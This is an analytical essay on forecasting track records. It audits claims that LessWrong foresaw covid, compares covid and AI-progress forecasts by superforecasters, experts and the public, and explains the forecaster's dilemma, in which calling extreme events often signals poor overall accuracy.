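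Much of Shumer's advice is sound despite these objections. He tells readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, spend an hour a day trying it on real work, build up savings and be careful about new debt. Like stocking a pantry, most of this takes little money or time and would be useful even if he is wrong about the economy. An hour a day is a larger commitment, and it may not be worthwhile for Coogan's surgeon.

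### Who warned about covid, and when

Some people trust those who extrapolate AI trends because they believe the same people saw covid coming. The claim is usually about the rationalists, an online community that grew up around the forum LessWrong and its essays on how to reason well, and that overlaps with effective altruism. In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, Bouchard (2025) compared LessWrong posts with what others were doing at the time and called the story "a complete myth". A LessWrong user had reached a similar conclusion in *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, counting only six relevant posts up to 20 February 2020, including one on the Effective Altruism Forum. The table combines the evidence from both audits and their readers' corrections.

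| Date in 2020 | On the two forums | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 24–28 January | An Effective Altruism Forum post gives a probability of global disaster; a LessWrong user starts a cautious thread on preparing | 37% of Americans in a poll are very concerned about spread in the US; some shops run out of masks |
| 2–5 February | A post on washing hands | The New York Times reports that many leading experts think a pandemic likely |
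| 10–20 February | Posts on lasting disability, forecasting and case statistics | Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, declares a health emergency |
| 24–26 February | Users discuss when to cancel a workshop | Share prices fall sharply; CDC tells Americans to prepare; San Francisco declares an emergency; Canada's health minister advises stockpiling |
| 27–29 February | A blogger urges readers to prepare, then reposts the essay on LessWrong | Shoppers empty the shelves of a Costco in Oregon |

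The blogger congratulated readers on being ahead of everyone else, but the essay reached LessWrong three days after the CDC warning. The top answer in the discussion about cancelling the workshop relied on the CDC's guidance. The record is very poor evidence that LessWrong as a whole beat the public health authorities.

The Effective Altruism Forum post of 26 January is the best counterexample. It gave a probability of more than 2% that the virus would kill over 50 million people within a year. This was much more specific than "this could be bad", and it came a week before the New York Times article. The deaths fell far short of 50 million, which is consistent with a 2% forecast, and a 2% chance of 50 million deaths is an expected loss of a million lives. However, the post was not unique, as one reader noted that its estimate agreed with forecasts on Metaculus. Bouchard's audit concentrates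 on LessWrong and doesn't discuss the post.

Her comparisons have weaknesses too. Expressing strong concern to a pollster is not the same as predicting a pandemic or preparing for one. One alarming newspaper article doesn't show that the press was ahead, since Vox had answered with a flat "No" two days earlier. Counting posts also measures foresight crudely. As one reader of the earlier audit pointed out, a perfect survival guide published on 11 February would have counted as a single post, and the many questions that followed would have looked like a late reaction. Other readers disputed the claim that the forum had lagged the stock market by a week. One argued that the real fall began on 24 February, not the 20th, which would cut the lag to about three days.

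Several members said they had acted early without posting about it. One had started preparing but felt no duty to announce it, because everyone else had the same information. According to another account, some rationalists decided in advance whom they wanted to be locked down with. These stories may well be true, and being willing to act on a small chance is arguably more useful than being first to mention it. But the people buying masks in January, most of whom had probably never heard of LessWrong, also acted early, and without a record of the members' private preparations the two groups can't be compared.

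A worker in an Australian emergency department said LessWrong had been two or three days ahead of the hospital's management. Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser to the British prime minister, credited the rationalists with convincing him that the country had to change course. Bouchard replies that Cummings may have been reading them instead of experts who were just as early. Cummings's testimony shows that the rationalists influenced someone powerful, but not that they were first.

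Whether the community was early therefore depends on whom one compares it with. In an April 2020 podcast interview that Bouchard quotes, Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher and effective altruist with a medical background, said he thought many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most people, especially non-experts. But he thought the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of effective altruists in working through the considerations that mattered for policy. He was also irritated by amateurs who confidently recommended measures such as cloth masks without consulting the research.

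The same problem affects other claims of early warning. In a discussion under the blog post *Experts shmexperts* (2020), one reader looked up a position paper of 26 January that warned about the virus. He found it so short on detail that it could have been about SARS, although researchers at Imperial College London had already produced more informative reports. Another reader brought up the hedge fund Bridgewater, which had reportedly bet more than $1 billion that stock markets would fall by March 2020. The Wall Street Journal had published that story on 22 November 2019, before anyone outside China was discussing the virus, so the bet could later look prophetic without having had anything to do with the pandemic.

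One of Bouchard's readers asked for similar audits of claims to have predicted AI progress, covering what people said beforehand, how specific they were, and whether others said the same. The reader also distinguished noticing a broad danger from being right about dates or mechanisms. Matthews credits the people he met in 2015 mostly with noticing the danger. By that standard, Herbert Simon also deserves credit for being open to powerful AI in 1965, when he thought machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

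## What was forecast before covid and before recent AI progress

It is hard to check whether someone noticed a danger early, but anyone can check a forecast with a number and a date. Several groups made such forecasts in the first months of covid, and others did before the recent advances in AI. Most of these forecasts were too low, though people who did badly on one question often did well on the next.

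### The superforecasters and the 200,000 cases

The best-known forecast is from 20 February 2020, when superforecasters gave a 3% chance that WHO would count more than 200,000 cases by 20 March. The Winton Centre called that "about as low as you'd go without claiming certainty". The superforecasters' March forecasts are more revealing, because the evidence was much stronger by then. According to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), in early March they gave up to a 96% chance that the count on 20 March would be between 100,000 and 200,000. On 13 March, two days after WHO declared a pandemic, they still gave that range 86% and a higher count only 13%. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

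On 12 March the count was 125,288, so it had to rise by another 74,712 in eight days to reach 200,000. It had just risen by about 7,000 in a day, and eight more increases of that size would not have been enough. But it would reach 200,000 if each day's increase was about 520 larger than the previous day's, and the latest increase had been about 2,000 larger than the one before. Eurasia Group itself noted that further spread and wider testing could "easily" take the count past 200,000, so a 13% chance was low.

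Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, including superforecasters, made a similar mistake about American cases. *Forecasting Newsletter April 2020* (2020) reports that they usually extended the past week's increase in a straight line, although the numbers were growing exponentially. They also failed to foresee a surge in testing until the day before it raised the count. One forecaster fitted an S-shaped curve instead, but also did pretty badly.

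In June 2020 TIME's Tara Law listed the forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 cases among the superforecasters' successes, noting that the world reached 200,000 one day early. It was quite a good guess for early February, when China had reported fewer than 25,000 cases. But the superforecasters had to say which range the count would fall in, and a month later they were almost certain of the wrong one.

The question writers also expected too few deaths. On 21 February, when WHO had reported about 2,000 deaths, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) invited forecasts of the total by 1 June. The highest answer was "More than 5,500", and the death toll had passed 5,500 by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline.

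The Metaculus median of 25 February, 6.3 million infections by the end of the year, was also far too low. By the end of the year, WHO had counted roughly 80 million confirmed cases, and many more people had been infected without being tested. Some Metaculus forecasts look far more accurate only because forecasters could keep changing them. In Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of novel coronavirus will be reported* (2020), the final median for European cases on 27 March was 302,000, and the actual number was 287,000. The question opened on 4 March and closed on 28 March, so the final median shows little about what people expected at the start. For the same reason, Good Judgment Open shows a final crowd forecast of 100% on the correct answer to the 200,000 question.

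### What disease modellers expected

Specialists did no better at first. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed experts in modelling infectious disease weekly, thirteen times between 18 February and 11 May 2020. Of the 41 experts who took part, between 15 and 22 answered each week. They predicted, among other things, how many confirmed cases the United States would have by Sunday. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities into one forecast.

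In the first four surveys, the median of the pooled forecast was on average 51% below the actual count, even though the experts were forecasting less than a week ahead. In the other nine, the average error was only 2.5%, though overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in such an average. On 9 March, the experts began receiving feedback on their earlier forecasts. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert also did worse than a rule that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any expert suggested.

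Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, describe the worst case. On 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers predicted the number of American cases on 29 March. Their pooled forecast gave an 80% chance that the number would be between 10,500 and 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, which was higher than 15 of the 18 had thought possible.

In the same survey, the group did much better on a question that looked harder. When the United States had fewer than 100 covid deaths, the pooled forecast put the chance of more than 100,000 by the end of the year at 66%, and the chance of more than 250,000 at about 45%. The COVID Tracking Project, which compiled state figures, eventually counted 336,802. A computational model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

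McAndrew and Reich repeated the question about deaths four times by early May. The pooled forecasts ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, too low by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.2. All five prediction ranges contained the actual number, but some were so wide that they were almost certain to. The range from 16 March started at 6,000 deaths, and the one from 30 March went up to 1.7 million. Even so, the March survey would have been useful to officials, because it put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths above one half when fewer than 100 people had died.

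The modellers may have done worse on cases because confirmed cases depend on testing, and they had badly misjudged how many infections testing was missing. They estimated that tests had found between 6% and 16% of American infections. Some models from 2021 suggest that the share could have been as low as 0.1% in the early weeks, though these are also very uncertain. A detection rate of 10% means ten infections for every known case, while a rate of 0.1% means a thousand. An expert could therefore understand exponential growth and still be surprised when laboratories began finding existing infections.

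Computational models did not clearly outperform people later in the pandemic. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two comparisons of short-term covid forecasts, one in Germany and Poland and the other in the United Kingdom. People's combined forecasts tended to be better than the models' for cases and worse for deaths. The same was true when the researchers counted only self-described experts.

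### British experts and the public in April 2020

Recchia and colleagues made the most direct comparison between experts and the public. They surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020, when the country was already in lockdown. Participants gave four estimates for the end of the year, each with a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows the median estimates. The third column covers the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

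| By 31 December 2020 | Experts | Most numerate public | All public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 |

The experts' forecasts of deaths look only slightly better than the public's. But the public's forecast would have been worse if two large errors hadn't partly cancelled out. The public underestimated the number of infections by a factor of about 25 and overestimated the fatality rate by a factor of more than three. Someone with those beliefs would probably have prepared for a rare and very lethal disease instead of a common one that killed about 1% of the people it infected.

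The experts and the public were both overconfident. If their ranges had been accurate, about three of the four answers would have fallen inside them. On average, the experts' ranges contained 1.8 of the answers, those of the most numerate members of the public 0.7, and those of the public as a whole 0.5.

Recchia and colleagues used the word "expert" loosely. They recruited the experts through social media, and 65 were statisticians while only 19 were epidemiologists. Participants had little incentive to think hard about their answers. The researchers also calculated infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate, so the second row is not independent of the others. These weaknesses affect the exact figures more than the comparison, because the gap between experts and the public was large on three of the four questions.

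Other surveys from that spring also produced low forecasts. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey from mid-March in which people predicted the number of covid deaths by the end of the year. Germany passed the median prediction 16 days later. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that British health workers forecast more accurately in March than other people did, but that both groups greatly underestimated the scale and duration of the pandemic.

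Recchia and colleagues mention evidence that Metaculus users, who are amateurs with practice in forecasting, beat disease modellers on several covid questions. But the modellers were closer on the number of American covid deaths in 2020. In early May, their median forecast was 256,000 and the Metaculus users' was 197,000. The CDC eventually counted 379,705.

### Recessions and the stock market

Nobody can score the stock market in the same way, because a share price has no date or probability attached. Slate Star Codex treats the record high of 12 February as a sign that analysts expected the economy to do well for the next few months. But a share price depends on interest rates and on expected profits over many years, so investors could have bought at the record price while thinking a pandemic quite possible.

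Superforecasters put the chance of an American recession at 18% in January 2020 and 36% by March, according to Good Judgment's *Will Coronavirus Cause a US Recession in 2020*. In the 6 March edition of Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), they gave a 51% chance that the euro area's output would not fall in any quarter between July 2019 and the end of 2020, down from as high as 78% a month earlier. The American economy went into recession that spring, and the euro area's output fell sharply in the first and second quarters.

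These errors were about consequences. Someone could have predicted the number of infections exactly without expecting governments to close most of the economy. The superforecasters' forecasts were moving in the right direction, but too slowly.

They may have done better after the shock. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews their forecasts on nine questions about when entertainment, sport, travel and schools would reopen, and calls them exceptionally accurate. But Good Judgment sells these forecasts, and nine questions is a small sample. Predicting how long a known disruption will last, as these questions required, is also a different skill from predicting that one will happen.

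### AI researchers and their milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded their answers in 2023 and found them remarkably good. Six milestones had come earlier than the median expert expected, and six had come later or had not yet come. The experts had given AI an even chance of writing the history essay by 2023, and he judged that it reached that milestone that year.

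Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 experts, most of them new, and this time their forecasts were very poor. Nine milestones had arrived by the time Alexander graded the forecasts, all sooner than the median expert expected. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had arrived before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the experts predicted this for 2027. Five others arrived with ChatGPT three months after the survey, though the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

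Alexander suspects that many of the experts picked a delay that sounded reasonable, such as six years for a problem that seemed hard but not impossible, rather than predicting a date. If the event happens late in 2022, an expert who always says "six years" will look prescient for the forecast made in 2016 and foolish for the one made in 2022. The two surveys give this idea some support, because the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later between them. It would have moved six years if all the experts had been repeating a fixed delay, and not at all if they had been predicting dates and had learned nothing new.

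The wording of a question could matter even more than the year it was asked. In 2016, experts gave a median of 2061 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for when every occupation would be fully automated. Grace considered these two ways of putting the same question. Since rewording it moved the median by 77 years, these forecasts can't be very informative about the date.

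Metaculus users have revised their forecasts too. Their median for the easier of two questions about general AI started at 2055, then dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It rose again, then fell steeply in April 2022, when Google published results for a larger language model. Alexander points out that if the later estimates were right, the users' forecast three years earlier had been off by about 25 years. By July 2026 the median was August 2028. Nobody can score these forecasts until the event happens, but the size of the revisions shows how unsure the forecasters should have been.

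### The tournament of 2022

The best evidence on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They went through four stages of discussion and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

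*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of these questions were about what AI systems could do. Three concerned scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to the actual outcomes.

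| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, though they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. If the four outcomes had been independent, together they would have shifted the odds toward the experts by a factor of about 65. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong about all of them.

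Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, but the experts were less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. Two fields are too few to show whether experts generally expect too much progress, but always following the more optimistic group would have led to large errors on hydrogen and carbon capture.

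Individual forecasters failed to beat either the "no change" rule or a rule that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule would have done badly on the olympiad question but scored well on these. A forecasting method can therefore have a good average on a mixed set of questions and still fail completely on the few about extraordinary outcomes.

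The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change", and it did not beat the trend. McAndrew and Reich had found something similar with covid: the pooled forecast ranked in the better half of the individual forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Combining forecasts cancels out people's separate mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as underestimating language models.

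### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at first | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
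| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are a little less impressive than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified while the survey was still open. The organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey began. Anyone who knew about o3 had much less progress left to predict. Still, the median forecast was close on most benchmarks, and the largest miss, on Cybench, was an underestimate. Some respondents had guessed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

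Forecasters also have to predict the flaws in the test. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified had stalled near 81%, and doubted that faulty problems explained it. Two months into 2026, OpenAI released an audit, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would have scored about 84%. The forecasters who said 88% may have judged AI's ability well but underestimated the benchmark's flaws. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) also describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of its questions, so the close match between 40% and 40.7% was partly luck.

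These forecasters were looking one year ahead, while those in 2022 were looking almost three years ahead. They were also different people, mostly AI Digest's social media followers and newsletter readers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that forecasters had learned from 2022. Half of the new group expected that by 2030 machines would be able to outperform human workers at everything. Those who expected such machines later made slightly more accurate forecasts, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

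The Forecasting Research Institute, which now surveys a standing panel of experts, said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. The panel's forecasts of general AI will take much longer to score. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected general AI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. General AI here means AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

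The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. In its scenario *AI 2027*, companies automate AI research and AI's abilities surge within a few years. When the project graded the scenario against what had happened, it found that progress had been slower. That is some evidence against the scenario's dates, but it tells us less about whether automated research would eventually produce such a surge.

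### Revenue, dangerous abilities and public concern

There are fewer forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory, and their record is more mixed. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning revenue at a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual rate was $30.4 billion, nearly twice the forecast, even though the respondents expected extremely fast progress.

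Epoch AI attributes this mainly to extraordinary growth, but the survey's low starting figure explains about half of the error. The organisers gave forecasters a revenue rate of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year the true rate was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times from $4.7 billion, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, so the forecasts would still have been too low, but by much less.

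But they overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. Some had expected job losses and fears about AI safety to alarm the public within the year.

They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for models acting on their own would, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it rose too. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. The average Brier score of these three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering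 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill, especially when OpenAI decides the ratings itself. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year was over, so nobody could score that forecast.

Benchmark scores are easier to forecast partly because forecasters can extend long series of past scores. Revenue has a shorter record, and many other social effects have hardly any. Revenue is also a poor measure of those effects, because customers may be paying to experiment with AI before it has changed much about their work.

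### The size and direction of the errors

When something grows exponentially, a forecast's error is often clearer in time than in cases or dollars. American covid cases rose from 33,404 on 22 March 2020 to 139,061 a week later, doubling about every 3.4 days. At that rate, they had passed the top of the modellers' 80% range less than three days before the date the forecast was for. At the rate AI revenue grew in 2025, it had passed the forecast of $16 billion about five months before the end of the year. The dates AI researchers predicted in 2022 for what ChatGPT could do were years too late.

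By this measure, the covid forecasts were much closer. But how much an error matters depends on how quickly people have to respond. A delay of a few days was harmful in March 2020, when cases could quadruple in a week, while a company that learned about ChatGPT's abilities several months late still had time to adjust.

Forecasters have also overestimated change. Covid and AI get so much attention because they turned out to be large, and forecasts of events that turned out to be large will tend to look low. By contrast, the 2014 Ebola epidemic turned out much smaller than many people feared. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for that epidemic, in which only 37% of the predictions of deaths came within 50% of the true number. Four of the seven best-case predictions were too high. In their view, both the covid and Ebola forecasters gave ranges that were too narrow,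 whether the outcome fell above or below them.

People also made different kinds of mistake about covid and AI. In March 2020, forecasters misjudged both the trend, by extending it in a straight line, and the consequences, by giving low odds to a recession. The modellers who were far off about the next two weeks had a reasonable idea of the scale of the deaths to come. AI forecasters in 2022 mostly misjudged the pace of progress. By 2025 a group of enthusiasts could predict benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead, but they misjudged the consequences, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern.

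The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy on such questions shows whose views on more distant dangers to trust. It divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A link could still exist, because the questions ranged from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, and someone could have scored well overall while misunderstanding AI.

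More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he has, that will be much stronger evidence for the experts' forecast than the opposite result would be for the superforecasters'.

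## Whether calling an extreme event shows forecasting skill

Tournament organisers score every question, whatever the answer, but elsewhere people mostly start checking forecasts after something terrible has happened. A 2012 account on the website of the radio station WBAA recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis it became popular to search the past for apocalyptic predictions that had come true. Days before Lehman Brothers collapsed, its writer had interviewed a man who made such a prediction, the Marxist economist Richard Wolff, and hadn't bothered to ask other economists about his views.

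People also look for someone who failed to warn them. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had been reduced to two years.

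Lerch and colleagues use both cases to introduce the "forecaster's dilemma". If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict one.

### Two calamities in a hundred outbreaks

Suppose two out of 100 outbreaks become calamities. One forecaster gives every outbreak a 90% chance of becoming a calamity, and another gives every outbreak a 2% chance. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

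| Forecaster | All 100 outbreaks | The two calamities only |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.794 | 0.01 |
| Always says 2% | 0.0196 | 0.96 |

Over all the outbreaks, the second forecaster's score is about forty times better. On the two calamities alone, the first forecaster looks almost infallible, and someone who always said 100% would have a perfect score. Neither forecaster can tell a dangerous outbreak from a harmless one, but the second knows how common the dangerous ones are.

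We can safely judge forecasters on cases grouped by what they predicted, but not on cases grouped by what happened. Only 2% of the outbreaks to which the first forecaster gave a 90% chance of calamity became calamities, so his forecasts were far too high.

The first forecaster's exaggeration leads listeners to take precautions that aren't worth the cost. This is a fault even if, as a defender might say, the Brier score ignores how much worse it is to miss a calamity than to raise a false alarm. Suppose a calamity costs 100 and a precaution that costs 5 would prevent all of it. The first forecaster's listeners take the precaution every time and spend 500, while the second's never take it and lose 200 in the two calamities.

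### A perfect forecaster who loses on the extremes

In the outbreak example, the second forecaster knows only the base rate. Lerch and colleagues show that the same thing can happen to a forecaster who knows everything anyone could know.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome was the sum of a part that could be known in advance and a part that was pure chance, and chance accounted for two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part and announced it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew nothing about individual cases and always announced the average, zero. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations, to every forecast. The table gives the average distance between forecast and outcome.

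| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist does about four times as badly as the perfect forecaster over all outcomes, but he does best of the three forecasters on the largest 5%.

This happens because an outcome usually needs luck to become extreme. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06. Chance accounts for two thirds of the variance and so for about two thirds of that average, which leaves only about 0.69 that could have been known in advance. The perfect forecaster therefore falls short by 1.37 on average. The extremist forecasts about 3.19 and overshoots by 1.13. He comes closer because he makes the same large error every time, and in these cases it happens to offset the effect of chance.

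This misleads people more when events are less predictable. If chance had accounted for only half of the variance, the perfect forecaster would have fallen short by 1.03 and the extremist would have overshot by 1.47, so the better forecaster would have been closer even on the extremes. The dilemma is therefore worst for events such as financial crises and new diseases, where it is hardest to tell in advance which case will be extreme.

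Lerch and colleagues found a milder reversal in real data. They compared four statistical models that forecast American inflation each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the model with the worst average score over the whole period had the best score in the quarters when inflation was highest. The model that was best overall came third in those quarters. Only about a tenth of the quarters counted as extreme, so the ranking for those quarters is based on roughly ten observations, and the two worst models overall had nearly equal scores. Still, someone who chose a model by its score in the high-inflation quarters would have picked the wrong one for general use.

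### Economists who called the surprises

The extremist in the simulation exaggerates by design. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that real forecasters who correctly predict extreme events tend to exaggerate too. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting, then found consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of economists. According to the summary that introduces Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the people in the experiments whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors.

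Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, describes Denrell and Fang's study of forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in a survey that asked about 50 economists to predict quantities such as inflation and interest rates. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who correctly predicted more of these outcomes had worse records overall. One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but his forecasts overall were off by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others.

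Sung Won Sohn, who ran a Californian bank, is a well-known example of a forecaster who correctly predicted an unexpected outcome. After visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, he concluded that consumers had money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005. Most economists expected inflation to fall. Sohn was right and came first in the survey, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rankings.

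Fang explains the pattern in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to a single striking piece of evidence predict them much more often, so they are also right about them more often.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose true values follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Forecasters see a signal equal to the true value plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. Error accounts for half of the signal's variance, so the best forecast is half the signal. A careful forecaster announces that forecast, while an overreacting one announces the whole signal. If true values above 2 count as extreme, about 228 of 10,000 cases will be extreme.

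| Forecaster | Extreme forecasts | Correct ones | Share correct | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 61% | 0.5 |
| Overreacting | 787 | 145 | 18% | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many extreme events, although his forecasts are twice as bad on average. If forecasters were split evenly between the two kinds, those who overreact would make ten out of every eleven correct predictions of extreme events.

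Denrell overstated the case when he told his interviewer that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". In this example, making an extreme forecast is a bad sign, because the overreacting forecaster makes 34 times as many as the careful one. But among forecasters who make one, those who turn out to be right are more likely to be careful than those who turn out to be wrong, because 61% of the careful forecaster's extreme calls are correct, compared with 18% of the overreacting forecaster's. Being right therefore raises the odds that the forecaster is careful by a factor of about three, which is not enough to offset the factor of 34.

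### How far the survey can be trusted

Three years of forecasts is a short record, and all the economists were forecasting the same economy. If growth and inflation both came in above expectations in one half-year, an economist who forecast high numbers for everything would get several calls right at once.

The extremes were also mild. If the average inflation forecast was 2.5%, an outcome of 3% would have qualified. The sample included nothing like a pandemic or a banking collapse, so the survey gives no direct evidence about people who foresaw one. Someone who makes an unusual inflation forecast every six months may be a very different kind of forecaster from someone who gives a single warning in twenty years.

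An unsigned post on the trading site Daily Speculations makes a more technical objection. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between an economist's share of correct extreme calls and his average error, and argues that the way Denrell and Fang measured those calls made such a result likely by chance. The objection has some merit. According to the post, the forecast and the outcome both had to be more than 20% away from the average prediction, but they didn't have to be close to each other. If the average prediction was 3%, an economist who said 6% could get credit for calling an outcome of 3.7%, although the average was much closer. Some of the "correct" calls may therefore have been poor forecasts. But this doesn't show that people who make such calls deserve their reputation, because the public is just as generous and will remember someone who predicted a depression as right if there is a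 bad recession.

The correlation is also only 0.53, so differences in extreme calls account for about 28% of the variation in average error. Some economists could therefore have made extreme calls and still been accurate on average.

Economists may make bold forecasts to get publicity as well as through poor judgement. Denrell said that he and Fang chose the survey because its economists had no incentive to be optimistic. However, *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), a study of the same newspaper's panel, cites research suggesting that professional forecasters may have reasons to be more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. Sohn's first place made headlines, and an economist who stays close to the average prediction will rarely come first. A sensible economist who wanted publicity might therefore exaggerate on purpose. His forecasts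 would be just as bad for anyone who relied on them, but we would learn little from them about how well he could forecast if he aimed for accuracy.

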